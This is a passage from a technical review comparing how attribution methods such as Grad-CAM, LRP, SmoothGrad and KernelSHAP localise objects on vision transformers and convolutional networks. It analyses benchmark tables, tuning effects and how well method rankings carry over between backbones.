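Giving every method the same number of attempts also helps, as Choe and colleagues did with 30 each. This isn't perfectly fair, since a method with five settings needs more attempts than a method with one. Publishing the spread of results over all attempts, as well as the best result, is therefore useful. When Choe and colleagues did this, CAM was among the methods least sensitive to their settings, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on OpenImages, while two later methods had standard deviations of 11.9 and 9.8 on CUB. They recommend CAM when no annotated images are available, which is sensible because the user then can't check whether a setting works.

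For a small validation set, researchers could also resample the 50 images many times and report how often each configuration ranks first. If the top configuration changes with every resample, the choice is unreliable. Once the maps have been scored, this takes almost no extra computation because it needs no new attributions.

### Moving the settings to another dataset

*Playing the Network Backward* also tests whether RG's settings fit only the images used to choose them. It applies the ImageNet-S settings unchanged to ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012. The comparison favours the baselines, because every baseline with tunable settings gets a new search on 556 VOC samples, each an image paired with one of its labelled classes. The test uses 2,743 other samples.

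| Method on PASCAL VOC 2012 | AL | Pointing game | Top-k | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG, chosen for localisation on ImageNet-S | 0.459 | 0.562 | 0.512 | 3.06 |
| RG, chosen for faithfulness on ImageNet-S | 0.351 | 0.538 | 0.508 | 2.63 |
| RG, default | 0.323 | 0.517 | 0.489 | 2.67 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.413 | 0.729 | 0.575 | 2.67 |
| AttnLRP, tuned on VOC | 0.404 | 0.602 | 0.542 | 2.31 |

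RG still leads in AL, with 0.459 against 0.413 for the best baseline. Its improvement over its own default also carries over, so the 50 ImageNet-S images can't have produced it by chance. However, the baselines had less of an advantage than it seems, because the strongest of them in AL, Chefer and colleagues' method, has no settings to tune.

The transfer also holds only for AL. In the pointing game, RG scores 0.562, compared with 0.729 for the method of Chefer and colleagues. RG trails AttnLRP on every score in the table except AL.

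In the new searches on VOC, the same configuration unexpectedly scored best on both localisation and faithfulness for each of LRP-ε, LRP-γ and AttnLRP. On the 50 ImageNet-S images, the best configuration for each of these methods on the ViT had differed between the two criteria. The datasets differ in other ways, but the VOC searches used eleven times as many samples, so part of the apparent conflict between localisation and faithfulness for these methods may have been selection noise. RG had no new search on VOC, but its two ImageNet-S settings still had very different AL scores there (0.459 and 0.351), and the setting with the lower AL still scored better on pixel flipping.

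## How do ViT-B/16, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 compare on the same images?

*Playing the Network Backward* ran its comparison on all three backbones with the same 565 ImageNet-S test images, object masks and scoring code. The score expected by chance is therefore the same for each network, and object size can't explain differences in score between them. Each map explains the image's correct label, even if the network predicted something else.

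These are the AL scores for the methods that the experimenters ran on all three networks. Methods with adjustable settings use the ones that localised best on the 50 validation images, and the Routing Game (RG) also appears with its default settings:

| Method | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.522 | 0.481 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.549 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.458 | 0.550 | 0.510 |
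| LRP-ε | 0.592 | 0.613 | 0.603 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.601 | 0.711 |
| LIME | 0.535 | 0.603 | 0.553 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.559 | 0.558 |
| RG, default | 0.509 | 0.619 | 0.693 |
| RG, chosen for localisation | 0.711 | 0.685 | 0.719 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.02 above and below each value. The pointing game (PG) and top-k intersection (TK) give a somewhat different picture:

| Method | PG: ViT-B/16 | PG: VGG-16 | PG: ResNet-50 | TK: ViT-B/16 | TK: VGG-16 | TK: ResNet-50 |
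|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.361 ± 0.04 | 0.738 ± 0.04 | 0.556 ± 0.04 | 0.386 ± 0.03 | 0.688 ± 0.02 | 0.568 ± 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.706 ± 0.04 | 0.782 ± 0.03 | 0.789 ± 0.03 | 0.675 ± 0.02 | 0.723 ± 0.02 | 0.738 ± 0.02 |
| LRP-γ | 0.873 ± 0.03 | 0.692 ± 0.04 | 0.842 ± 0.03 | 0.816 ± 0.02 | 0.704 ± 0.02 | 0.822 ± 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.897 ± 0.03 | 0.972 ± 0.01 | 0.926 ± 0.02 | 0.686 ± 0.03 | 0.814 ± 0.02 | 0.716 ± 0.03 |
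| KernelSHAP | 0.961 ± 0.02 | 0.954 ± 0.02 | 0.965 ± 0.02 | 0.823 ± 0.02 | 0.820 ± 0.02 | 0.818 ± 0.02 |
| RG, default | 0.724 ± 0.04 | 0.759 ± 0.04 | 0.752 ± 0.04 | 0.699 ± 0.02 | 0.691 ± 0.02 | 0.756 ± 0.02 |
| RG, chosen for localisation | 0.825 ± 0.03 | 0.736 ± 0.04 | 0.763 ± 0.03 | 0.788 ± 0.02 | 0.673 ± 0.02 | 0.760 ± 0.02 |

### A large deficit for gradients only

Plain gradients localise much worse on the ViT than on either convolutional network. The highest-valued pixel falls on the object in 36% of images for the ViT, 74% for VGG-16 and 56% for ResNet-50. On all three metrics, the ViT's interval lies entirely below those of both convolutional networks.

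SmoothGrad removes most of this deficit. The AL gap between VGG-16 and the ViT shrinks from 0.111 to 0.016, and the pointing-game gap from 0.377 to 0.076. Integrated Gradients still leaves an AL gap of 0.092. Smoothing the finished gradient maps by averaging over 16 by 16 cells helps the ViT much less than SmoothGrad does, raising its hit rate only from 0.361 to 0.382, while VGG-16's rises from 0.738 to 0.812. The problem with the ViT's gradient maps must therefore be more than a few stray bright pixels.

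KernelSHAP shows no deficit, with AL of 0.565, 0.559 and 0.558 on the three networks. The three scores stay within 0.01 of each other when one random tied pixel decides the hit, so the tie rule in the pointing game doesn't explain the agreement. KernelSHAP is one of the fairest methods for comparing networks because it uses only their inputs and outputs, and the experimenters ran it with the same settings on each. Its superpixels are also the same for each network, since they depend only on the image.

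This suggests that the three networks rely on the object to a similar extent, but the evidence isn't conclusive. LIME, like KernelSHAP, divides each picture into about 80 superpixels, but it gives VGG-16 the highest AL, at 0.603, compared with 0.553 for ResNet-50 and 0.535 for the ViT. The difference between the two methods' results must come from how they perturb the image and fit their regression. LIME fills a removed superpixel with its own mean colour and uses 1,000 altered copies, while KernelSHAP fills it with the mean colour of the whole image and uses about 2,200.

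The two convolutional networks also differ by as much as 0.11 in AL. LRP-γ scores 0.601 on VGG-16 and 0.711 on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM, which the experimenters ran only on the convolutional networks, scores 0.557 on VGG-16 and 0.664 on ResNet-50, even though ResNet-50's final grid is coarser. With plain gradients, VGG-16 leads by 0.041. Results for VGG-16 are therefore a poor guide to convolutional networks in general.

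### The order depends on the metric

LRP-γ has a much higher AL score on ResNet-50 (0.711) than on the ViT (0.644). Its top-k intersection scores are almost equal on the two models, and its pointing game score is slightly higher on the ViT, although the intervals overlap.

With RG's default settings, the gap between the ViT and VGG-16 also depends on the metric. The ViT is 0.110 behind in AL but only 0.035 behind in the pointing game, and it is 0.008 ahead in top-k intersection. LRP-ε has an AL of 0.592 on the ViT and 0.613 on VGG-16, but its pointing-game scores (0.834 and 0.832) and top-k scores (0.746 and 0.745) are nearly equal. With both methods, the ViT's highest pixels are on the object about as often as VGG-16's. The ViT's maps have more attribution outside the object, which lowers AL but doesn't affect metrics that use only the highest-ranked pixels.

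The resolution of the maps also affects the comparison. With LRP-γ, the ViT leads VGG-16 by 0.181 in the pointing game, but averaging over 16 by 16 cells reduces the lead to 0.060. With RG's localisation settings, averaging reduces the ViT's lead over VGG-16 from 0.089 to 0.015, and ResNet-50 then scores higher than both.

### The order depends on the settings

With RG's default settings, VGG-16 leads the ViT in AL by 0.619 to 0.509. With the settings chosen for localisation, the ViT leads by 0.711 to 0.685. The two LRP rules move in the same direction, as their AL scores show:

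| Method and choice | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT minus VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG, default | 0.509 | 0.619 | 0.693 | −0.110 |
| RG, chosen for faithfulness | 0.549 | 0.640 | 0.674 | −0.091 |
| RG, chosen for localisation | 0.711 | 0.685 | 0.719 | +0.026 |
| LRP-γ, chosen for faithfulness | 0.614 | 0.615 | 0.700 | −0.001 |
| LRP-γ, chosen for localisation | 0.644 | 0.601 | 0.711 | +0.043 |
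| LRP-ε, chosen for faithfulness | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.637 | −0.057 |
| LRP-ε, chosen for localisation | 0.592 | 0.613 | 0.603 | −0.021 |

The ViT does best relative to VGG-16 when the settings are chosen for localisation. For the LRP rules, this is partly because VGG-16 has a higher AL with the settings chosen for faithfulness than with those chosen for localisation. For RG, it is mainly because AL varies much more with temperature on the ViT than on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, temperature hardly affects AL, which stays between 0.709 and 0.733 at all eight values.

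RG's tuning improved all three localisation scores on the ViT but only AL on VGG-16. VGG-16's AL rose from 0.619 to 0.685, while its pointing game score fell from 0.759 to 0.736 and its top-k intersection from 0.691 to 0.673. As a result, the tuned ViT leads VGG-16 only narrowly in AL, but by 0.089 in the pointing game and 0.115 in top-k intersection.

RG has a setting for attention noise that exists only on the ViT, but this can't be the only reason for the reversal. In a rough check using the sweeps, the ViT still leads with that setting switched off. Its AL is 0.671, compared with 0.645 for VGG-16, both at a temperature of 0.4 and a stabiliser of 0.1.

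But a slightly different validation result could have removed most of the ViT's lead over VGG-16. Raising VGG-16's stabiliser from 0.1 to 1 and leaving its temperature at 0.3 gives an AL of 0.702, only 0.009 below the ViT's 0.711. This configuration was among the candidates but didn't score best on the 50 validation images, and it would be wrong to choose it now based on its test score.

### Is the ViT's lead over VGG-16 real?

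The 95% intervals for the two tuned AL scores overlap, at 0.692 to 0.730 for the ViT and 0.665 to 0.705 for VGG-16. The overlap alone doesn't show whether the two networks differ, because both were tested on the same images. An image with a large object probably gets a high AL on both, so the difference between the networks should vary less than it would with two separate sets of images.

Estimated from the published intervals, the 95% interval for the lead of 0.026 would be about −0.002 to 0.054 if the two networks' scores were independent, and about 0.006 to 0.046 if their correlation were 0.5. The lead may therefore be statistically significant on these images, but *Playing the Network Backward* reports tests only between methods on the same network. A direct test would subtract one network's score from the other's for each image.

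VGG-16's lead of 0.110 at the default settings and the ViT's deficit with plain gradients are both far too big to be sampling noise.

Even a significant difference would apply only to these three trained networks, because resampling the images doesn't show how much retraining would change the scores. The networks are the standard checkpoints from torchvision, PyTorch's image library, and they differ in training recipe as well as architecture. The images cover only 50 classes from one dataset, and the experiment on PASCAL VOC covered only the ViT.

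The methods also change between networks, even when the name stays the same. On the ViT, LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions in every linear layer, with γ = 2. On VGG-16, the configuration chosen for localisation does this only in the convolutional layers, with γ = 0.25, and uses LRP-ε for the fully connected layers and a special rule at the pixels. ResNet-50 uses the same combination of rules as VGG-16, but with γ = 2. These choices could explain part of the difference between 0.644, 0.601 and 0.711.

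RG needs a rule for attention on the ViT, and VGG-16 has nothing comparable. Replacing the standard rule, which holds the attention weights fixed, with ordinary gradients through the attention layers lowered AL from 0.711 to 0.624. The attention-noise setting doesn't work with ordinary gradients, and losing it accounts for about 0.040 of the drop. The remaining 0.047 comes from the rule itself, which is more than the ViT's lead over VGG-16.

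A good AL score can also come partly from structure that remains after the trained weights are randomised. After randomisation, the tuned RG maps still had a rank correlation with the original maps of 0.450 on the ViT, 0.284 on VGG-16 and 0.180 on ResNet-50. The ViT's AL score of 0.711 may therefore depend more on such structure than the other two scores do. The comparison is slightly unfair to the ViT, because the randomisation left its position codes, its class token and some of its attention weights unchanged.

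### TS-CAM and CAM, an earlier comparison

In *TS-CAM*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2021) compared a transformer with VGG-16 on weakly supervised object localisation. They argued that CAM tends to highlight only part of an object because convolutions combine information from small neighbourhoods. They expected self-attention to cover more of the object because it connects distant patches.

Their method changes the classifier. They started with DeiT-S, removed its classification head and added a convolutional layer that turns the patch tokens into one map $S_c$ for each class c. The average of this map is the class score, much as in CAM. They then trained the modified network for 12 epochs on ImageNet or 60 on the CUB bird dataset. A separate map $A_*$ averages the class token's attention over all heads and layers. It doesn't depend on the class. The final map multiplies the two at each position:

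$$M_c = A_* \otimes S_c$$

Gao and colleagues thresholded the map, drew a box and counted a success if its IoU with an annotated box was above 0.5. They also tested the two parts of their map separately. These are the success rates in percent. "Class known" ignores whether the classifier was right, and "class correct" also requires the top prediction to be right:

| Map and network | ImageNet, class known | ImageNet, class correct | CUB, class known | CUB, class correct |
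|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, VGG-16 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 44.2 |
| Class map alone, DeiT-S | 46.0 | 34.9 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Attention alone, DeiT-S | 54.7 | 43.0 | 73.0 | 58.9 |
| TS-CAM, DeiT-S | 67.6 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 71.3 |

TS-CAM on DeiT-S clearly beats CAM on VGG-16, by nearly 9 points on ImageNet, but the two rows in between make it hard to credit the transformer alone. The class map, the closest equivalent to CAM, scores 13 points lower on DeiT-S than CAM does on VGG-16 on the same dataset. Attention alone also scores below CAM on ImageNet when the class is known.

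The errors only partly support the explanation about object parts. On CUB, boxes that covered just part of the bird made up 21.9% of results for VGG-16 and 6.3% for TS-CAM. On ImageNet, the figures were 3.85% and 3.78%. TS-CAM's advantage on ImageNet came more from making fewer errors of other kinds, such as boxes that were too large or included several objects.

These scores also measure something different from AL, since a box can be correct even if much of the map's attribution lies on background inside it. The experiment shows that a modified transformer can produce good boxes, but not that an ordinary ViT's attribution maps put more of their total on the object than VGG-16's do.

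VGG-16 soon caught up on this task. *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* (2023) lists another method from 2021 that reached 71.7% on ImageNet and 89.3% on CUB with VGG-16 when the class was known, both above TS-CAM. When the class also had to be correct, it scored 52.0% and 69.3%, slightly below TS-CAM. VGG-16 apparently localised objects at least as well but misclassified more images.

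Transformers and convolutional networks still scored similarly with later methods. *Spatial-Aware Token for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2023) reports best ImageNet results of 73.1% for DeiT-S and 72.1% for ResNet-50 when the class is known.

Small score differences between papers are weak evidence here because even the same baseline's score varies. For plain CAM on ResNet-50, with the class known, *Spatial-Aware Token for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* gives an ImageNet score of 51.9% and *Background Activation Suppression for Weakly Supervised Object Localization and Semantic Segmentation* gives 60.6%. Murtaza and colleagues got 64.1% using the threshold that scored best on the test boxes. This 12-point spread is larger than TS-CAM's lead over CAM on VGG-16. When Murtaza and colleagues chose all settings and thresholds on validation boxes, one DeiT-S method scored 61.8%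 on ImageNet, about 2 points below CAM on ResNet-50.

### Other comparisons

*Saliency-Bench* (2023) includes VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 and covers eight datasets, from pet photographs to X-rays of luggage. It applies six attribution methods to the convolutional networks but uses only attention maps for the ViT, so differences between them may come from the method rather than the backbone. The method can change the score substantially. *Playing the Network Backward* reports an AL of 0.447 for attention rollout and 0.644 for LRP-γ, both on ViT-B/16.

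The ranking of the networks again depends on the metric. On the pet photographs, the ViT's attention maps have a mean IoU of 0.306, compared with 0.172 for the best method on VGG-19 and 0.186 for the best on ResNet-18. In the pointing game, the ViT scores 0.273, compared with 0.324 for the best method on VGG-19 and 0.374 for the best on ResNet-18.

The comparison between VGG-19 and ResNet-18 is more direct because both were tested with the same six methods. ResNet-18 has the higher mean IoU in 46 of the 48 combinations of method and dataset. Integrated Gradients scores higher on ResNet-18 than on VGG-19 in all eight datasets, whereas in *Playing the Network Backward* it has a higher AL on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the networks and metrics differ, but they are another reason not to rank backbones from one study.

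Some of the benchmark's numbers are also hard to reconcile. On images from PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 has a mean IoU of 0.496, yet its highest-valued pixel is on the object in only 22% of images. Maps that overlap objects this well would normally peak on them much more often.

Hesse and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison in their experiment on cartoon birds. They fine-tuned VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from ImageNet weights on the same images with the same schedule, changing only the initial learning rate. The training recipe is therefore less likely to explain differences between the three networks on the birds than on ImageNet-S.

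Several newer comparisons leave out VGG networks. Nishankar and colleagues tested eight backbones, including ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but no VGG. *XAI-Units* (2025) trained a small convolutional network and a small ViT from scratch on the same synthetic images, using five random starts for each. More than 90% of the convolutional network's attribution was inside the target shape, compared with about 70% of the ViT's. The dataset had only 3,000 images, very few for training a ViT from scratch, so the gap may not apply to large pretrained models.

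On chest X-rays, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports almost the same localisation score for plain gradients on ViT-L/16, a larger ViT (0.290), as on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet (0.292). Grad-CAM did worse on the ViT, with 0.203 against 0.266. Vision transformers therefore do not always show the large deficit for plain gradients found on ImageNet-S.

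## Do method rankings carry over from convolutional networks to transformers?

Someone who has found that Grad-CAM localises best on ResNet-50 and is switching to a vision transformer needs to know whether Grad-CAM is still the best choice. They can't learn this by comparing the two networks' average scores. If every method scored 0.2 lower on the transformer, the average would drop but the ranking would stay the same. The two networks could also have equal averages but rank the methods in opposite orders.

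Nishankar and colleagues built their August 2026 benchmark to test whether rankings carry over. They ran 13 methods on eight backbones, using the same 1,000 ImageNet-S images. The backbones include one purely convolutional network, ResNet-50, and one standard ViT, ViT-B/16. The other six are newer designs without a class token. Swin-B limits attention to local windows, PVT-v2 shrinks the grid that each token attends to, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid over the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with transformer layers. EfficientViT-B1 and B2 replace softmax attention with a linear form that takes less compute.

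VarGrad computes gradients for noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, but takes their variance instead of their mean. GradientSHAP is a variant of Integrated Gradients that samples its baselines and intermediate points at random.

The team didn't tune any method for individual backbones. For Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, they used each network's final feature map, except on ViT-B/16, where they used the input to the last transformer block. ViT-B/16's classifier takes only the class token as input, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient.

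These are the pointing-game scores, with the bounding box as the target and a chance floor of 0.59:

| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileViT-v2 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
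| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
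| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.64 | – | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | – | 0.83 | – | – | – | – | – |

Grad-CAM ranks first on ResNet-50 and stays first on ViT-B/16, with a score of 0.93, but it comes last on EfficientViT-B2, where it scores below chance. Grad-CAM++ scores almost as well as Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but it has the worst score on ViT-B/16, at 0.49, and reaches 1.00 on Swin-B. RISE goes from joint last on ResNet-50 to joint second on EfficientViT-B1. SmoothGrad is the most consistent method. Among the 11 methods that run on every backbone, it never ranks below joint fourth and has the best average rank.

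### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. If n methods have no tied scores and $d_j$ is the difference between method j's two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Among themselves, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, occlusion, LIME and plain gradients rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ResNet-50, and 1, 5, 3, 2 and 4 on ViT-B/16. The squared rank differences add up to 14, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. Without Grad-CAM++, the two rankings differ only in the order of occlusion and LIME, and ρ is 0.80. With so few methods, a large drop in rank for one method can make two otherwise similar rankings look almost unrelated.

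Nishankar and colleagues calculated this correlation for every pair of backbones, using the 11 methods that run on all eight. The average is 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48. Randomly shuffled rankings would give an average of about 0, so the rankings agree somewhat, but not enough to choose a method reliably.

The average correlation over all pairs is 0.35, but it rises to 0.63 without the two EfficientViTs. Based on the published scores, ResNet-50 has a correlation of 0.62 to 0.82 with Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, and 0.48 with ViT-B/16. Its correlation is only 0.17 with EfficientViT-B2 and −0.15 with EfficientViT-B1.

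Much of the disagreement also comes from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Leaving out Grad-CAM++ raises the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from 0.48 to 0.73, and leaving out both raises the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to 0.87. The correlation with EfficientViT-B1 is still lower, at 0.33, partly because RISE does so well there. So a ranking from ResNet-50 is a fair guide to most of the other methods on most of these transformers, but a poor guide to the Grad-CAM family.

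Ranks are also arbitrary when scores are close. On MobileViT-v2, nine of the 11 methods score between 0.88 and 0.92, so changing a few images could reorder most of the list. This noise lowers the correlation even if the true rankings are the same.

The scores may be noisier than expected from 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, about half of the rounded scores should end in an odd digit, but only two of the 55 scores for these 11 methods on PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViTs do. Scores from 50 images would show this pattern, because each hit would add exactly 0.02. Nishankar and colleagues state that they used all 1,000 images for every score, so the reason is unclear. If they used 50, a score of 0.90 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Grad-CAM's sharp drop on EfficientViT-B2 would still be far larger than that error, but many of the smaller changes in rank could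 be noise.

### The ranking under exact masks

The team calculated the share of attribution inside the exact mask, which doesn't saturate as the box score does, for only six of the methods. The chance floor is 0.18:

| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileViT-v2 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B1 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
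| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

VarGrad ties with Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and MobileViT-v2 and beats it on PVT-v2 and both EfficientViTs, but Grad-CAM is clearly ahead on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. A user who picked VarGrad because it did well on ResNet-50 would get a score 0.16 lower on ViT-B/16 than with Grad-CAM.

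VarGrad's high scores may be partly because variance squares the differences between gradients. Squaring makes large values larger relative to small ones, which concentrates the map. On ResNet-50, VarGrad and SmoothGrad have almost the same pointing-game score, but the share of attribution on the object is 0.12 higher for VarGrad.

The largest reversal in the pointing game nearly disappears with exact masks. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ ranks last of six methods in the pointing game but second with exact masks, ahead of all four gradient methods. Its highest pixel often falls outside the box, but its attribution is fairly well placed overall. For the same six methods, the rank correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is 0.56 in the pointing game and 0.82 with exact masks. Grad-CAM, by contrast, comes last on EfficientViT-B2 under both scores.

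SmoothGrad's previously steady rank drops to fourth of six on MaxViT-S and last on MobileViT-v2. The masked scores don't include LIME or occlusion, so these results can't show whether either method would keep its rank.

### What the eight backbones can support

The benchmark includes only one convolutional network, ResNet-50, so it can't show whether ResNet-50's method rankings differ more from ViT-B/16's than from those of another convolutional network, such as a VGG or a second ResNet. The backbones also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of architecture and size. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to which methods fail where, rather than by how much.

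The significance test ranks the 11 methods on each backbone and compares their average ranks. Each backbone counts as one observation, so there are only eight. Two methods must differ by at least 5.34 ranks on average, about half the scale, for the difference to be significant. In the pointing game, SmoothGrad significantly outperforms only plain gradients and gradient × input. The results also come from one random seed, which matters for randomised methods such as SmoothGrad, VarGrad and RISE.

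Default settings avoid the unequal tuning that complicates other comparisons, but the results then depend on the defaults as well as the method. A different layer might help Grad-CAM on one backbone and hurt it on another. Because the maps explain each network's predicted class, maps from two networks may explain different classes on the same image.

A ranking from ResNet-50 also can't include methods that need attention layers, such as AttnLRP, which scores 0.83 on ViT-B/16 and ranks fourth among the 13 methods. The software has no suitable AttnLRP rules for the six newer transformers, so even a ranking from ViT-B/16 wouldn't transfer to them completely.

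The benchmark provides little evidence on whether faithfulness rankings carry over. Faithfulness correlation, which compares attribution with the change in output after altering random sets of pixels, did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57). Its averages were all between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for individual images typically varied by more than 0.2.

### Other studies with the same methods on both kinds of network

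*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) found that score levels changed much more than method rankings. The researchers divided each ImageNet image into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between each patch's attribution and the drop in the class score when it was deleted. Before testing, they trained each network further on images with one random patch missing, so that such images would be familiar.

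On this test, VGG-16 scored higher than ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16 scored lower. The order of the methods stayed fairly stable across the three networks. Some methods could be applied to the ViT but not to the convolutional networks, and one of these, Chefer and colleagues' version of LRP, shared first place on the ViT with a form of Integrated Gradients. The test measures how well a map predicts the effect of a deletion, so a method can do well by correctly marking background that the network uses.

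Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 14 attribution methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and the transformer DeiT. They used 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and complexity, but left out localisation because measuring it requires annotations. They concluded that rankings usually carry over, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family.

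In their image results, method rankings carried over better for faithfulness than for stability. The published average ranks of the 14 methods correlate at 0.72 between convolutional networks and transformers for faithfulness, but only 0.35 for stability. GradientSHAP, which they call Expected Gradients, ranked first for faithfulness on both kinds of network. Grad-CAM++ fell from fourth of 14 on the convolutional networks to 14th of 17 on the transformer, where the ranking also included three attention methods. The team used different propagation rules for LRP on the transformer, so the method itself changed.

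Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, measured whether maps change when they should. Consistency is the similarity between maps before and after a harmless alteration, such as flipping or brightening the image, that leaves the prediction the same. If the alteration moves the object, they reverse the movement on the map before comparing. Sensitivity is how much the map changes when the prediction changes, either because of the alteration or because they use an earlier training checkpoint. COSE combines the two:

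$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A map needs both consistency and sensitivity to score high. A map that never changes is perfectly consistent but has no sensitivity. Neither property requires attribution to fall on the object, so a method could put all its attribution on the background and still score well.

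One study tested seven methods on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T with five datasets. On average, every method scored higher on the two transformers than on the two convolutional networks. Grad-CAM had the highest score in 65% of the settings. The ranking on ResNet-50 was often a good guide to the ranking on ViT-B/16. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.70 over the five datasets, but it ranged from 0.93 on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, to 0.29 on CUB, a set of birds. On CUB, Grad-CAM ranked sixth of seven on ResNet-50 and first on ViT-B/16.

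In studies that remove pixels, the choice of replacement pixels can change the ranking of methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine kinds of replacement on ResNet50V2 and a ViT. In the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, the ranking depended on the replacement on both networks. In the insertion test, which adds those pixels to an image without information, the ranking depended on the replacement more on the ViT than on the ResNet. A ranking that changes between the two networks may therefore reflect the replacement as well as the methods. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant and colleagues, 2023) found little agreement, even on a ViT alone, between metrics meant to measure the same property.

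The ranking of attribution methods can depend as much on the task as on the network. On ImageNet-S, Grad-CAM puts more attribution on the object than plain gradients do, on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. On the chest X-rays in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, plain gradients have higher relevance rank accuracy than Grad-CAM on both the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and ViT-L/16. The ranking is the same on both networks within each study but reverses between the studies, which differ in both images and metric.

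### Convolutional networks disagree too

The missing comparison in the eight-backbone benchmark is between two convolutional networks. *Playing the Network Backward* provides one for localisation, and COSE provides one for its own measure. These rank correlations come from the published scores:

| Scores | Methods | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 and another convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
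| *Playing the Network Backward*, AL | 8 | 1.00 | 0.86 (VGG-16) |
| *Playing the Network Backward*, pointing game | 6 | 0.94 | 0.54 (VGG-16) |
| Daroya and colleagues, COSE, average over datasets | 7 | 0.70 | 0.17 (ConvNeXt) |

In all three rows, the method ranking on ResNet-50 is closer to the ranking on the ViT than to the ranking on the other convolutional network. The two rows from *Playing the Network Backward* use the settings chosen for localisation for tunable methods. The 1.00 is partly luck, since KernelSHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad are within 0.01 of each other on ResNet-50. That study also left out Grad-CAM++ and RISE, which account for much of the disagreement between these two networks in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

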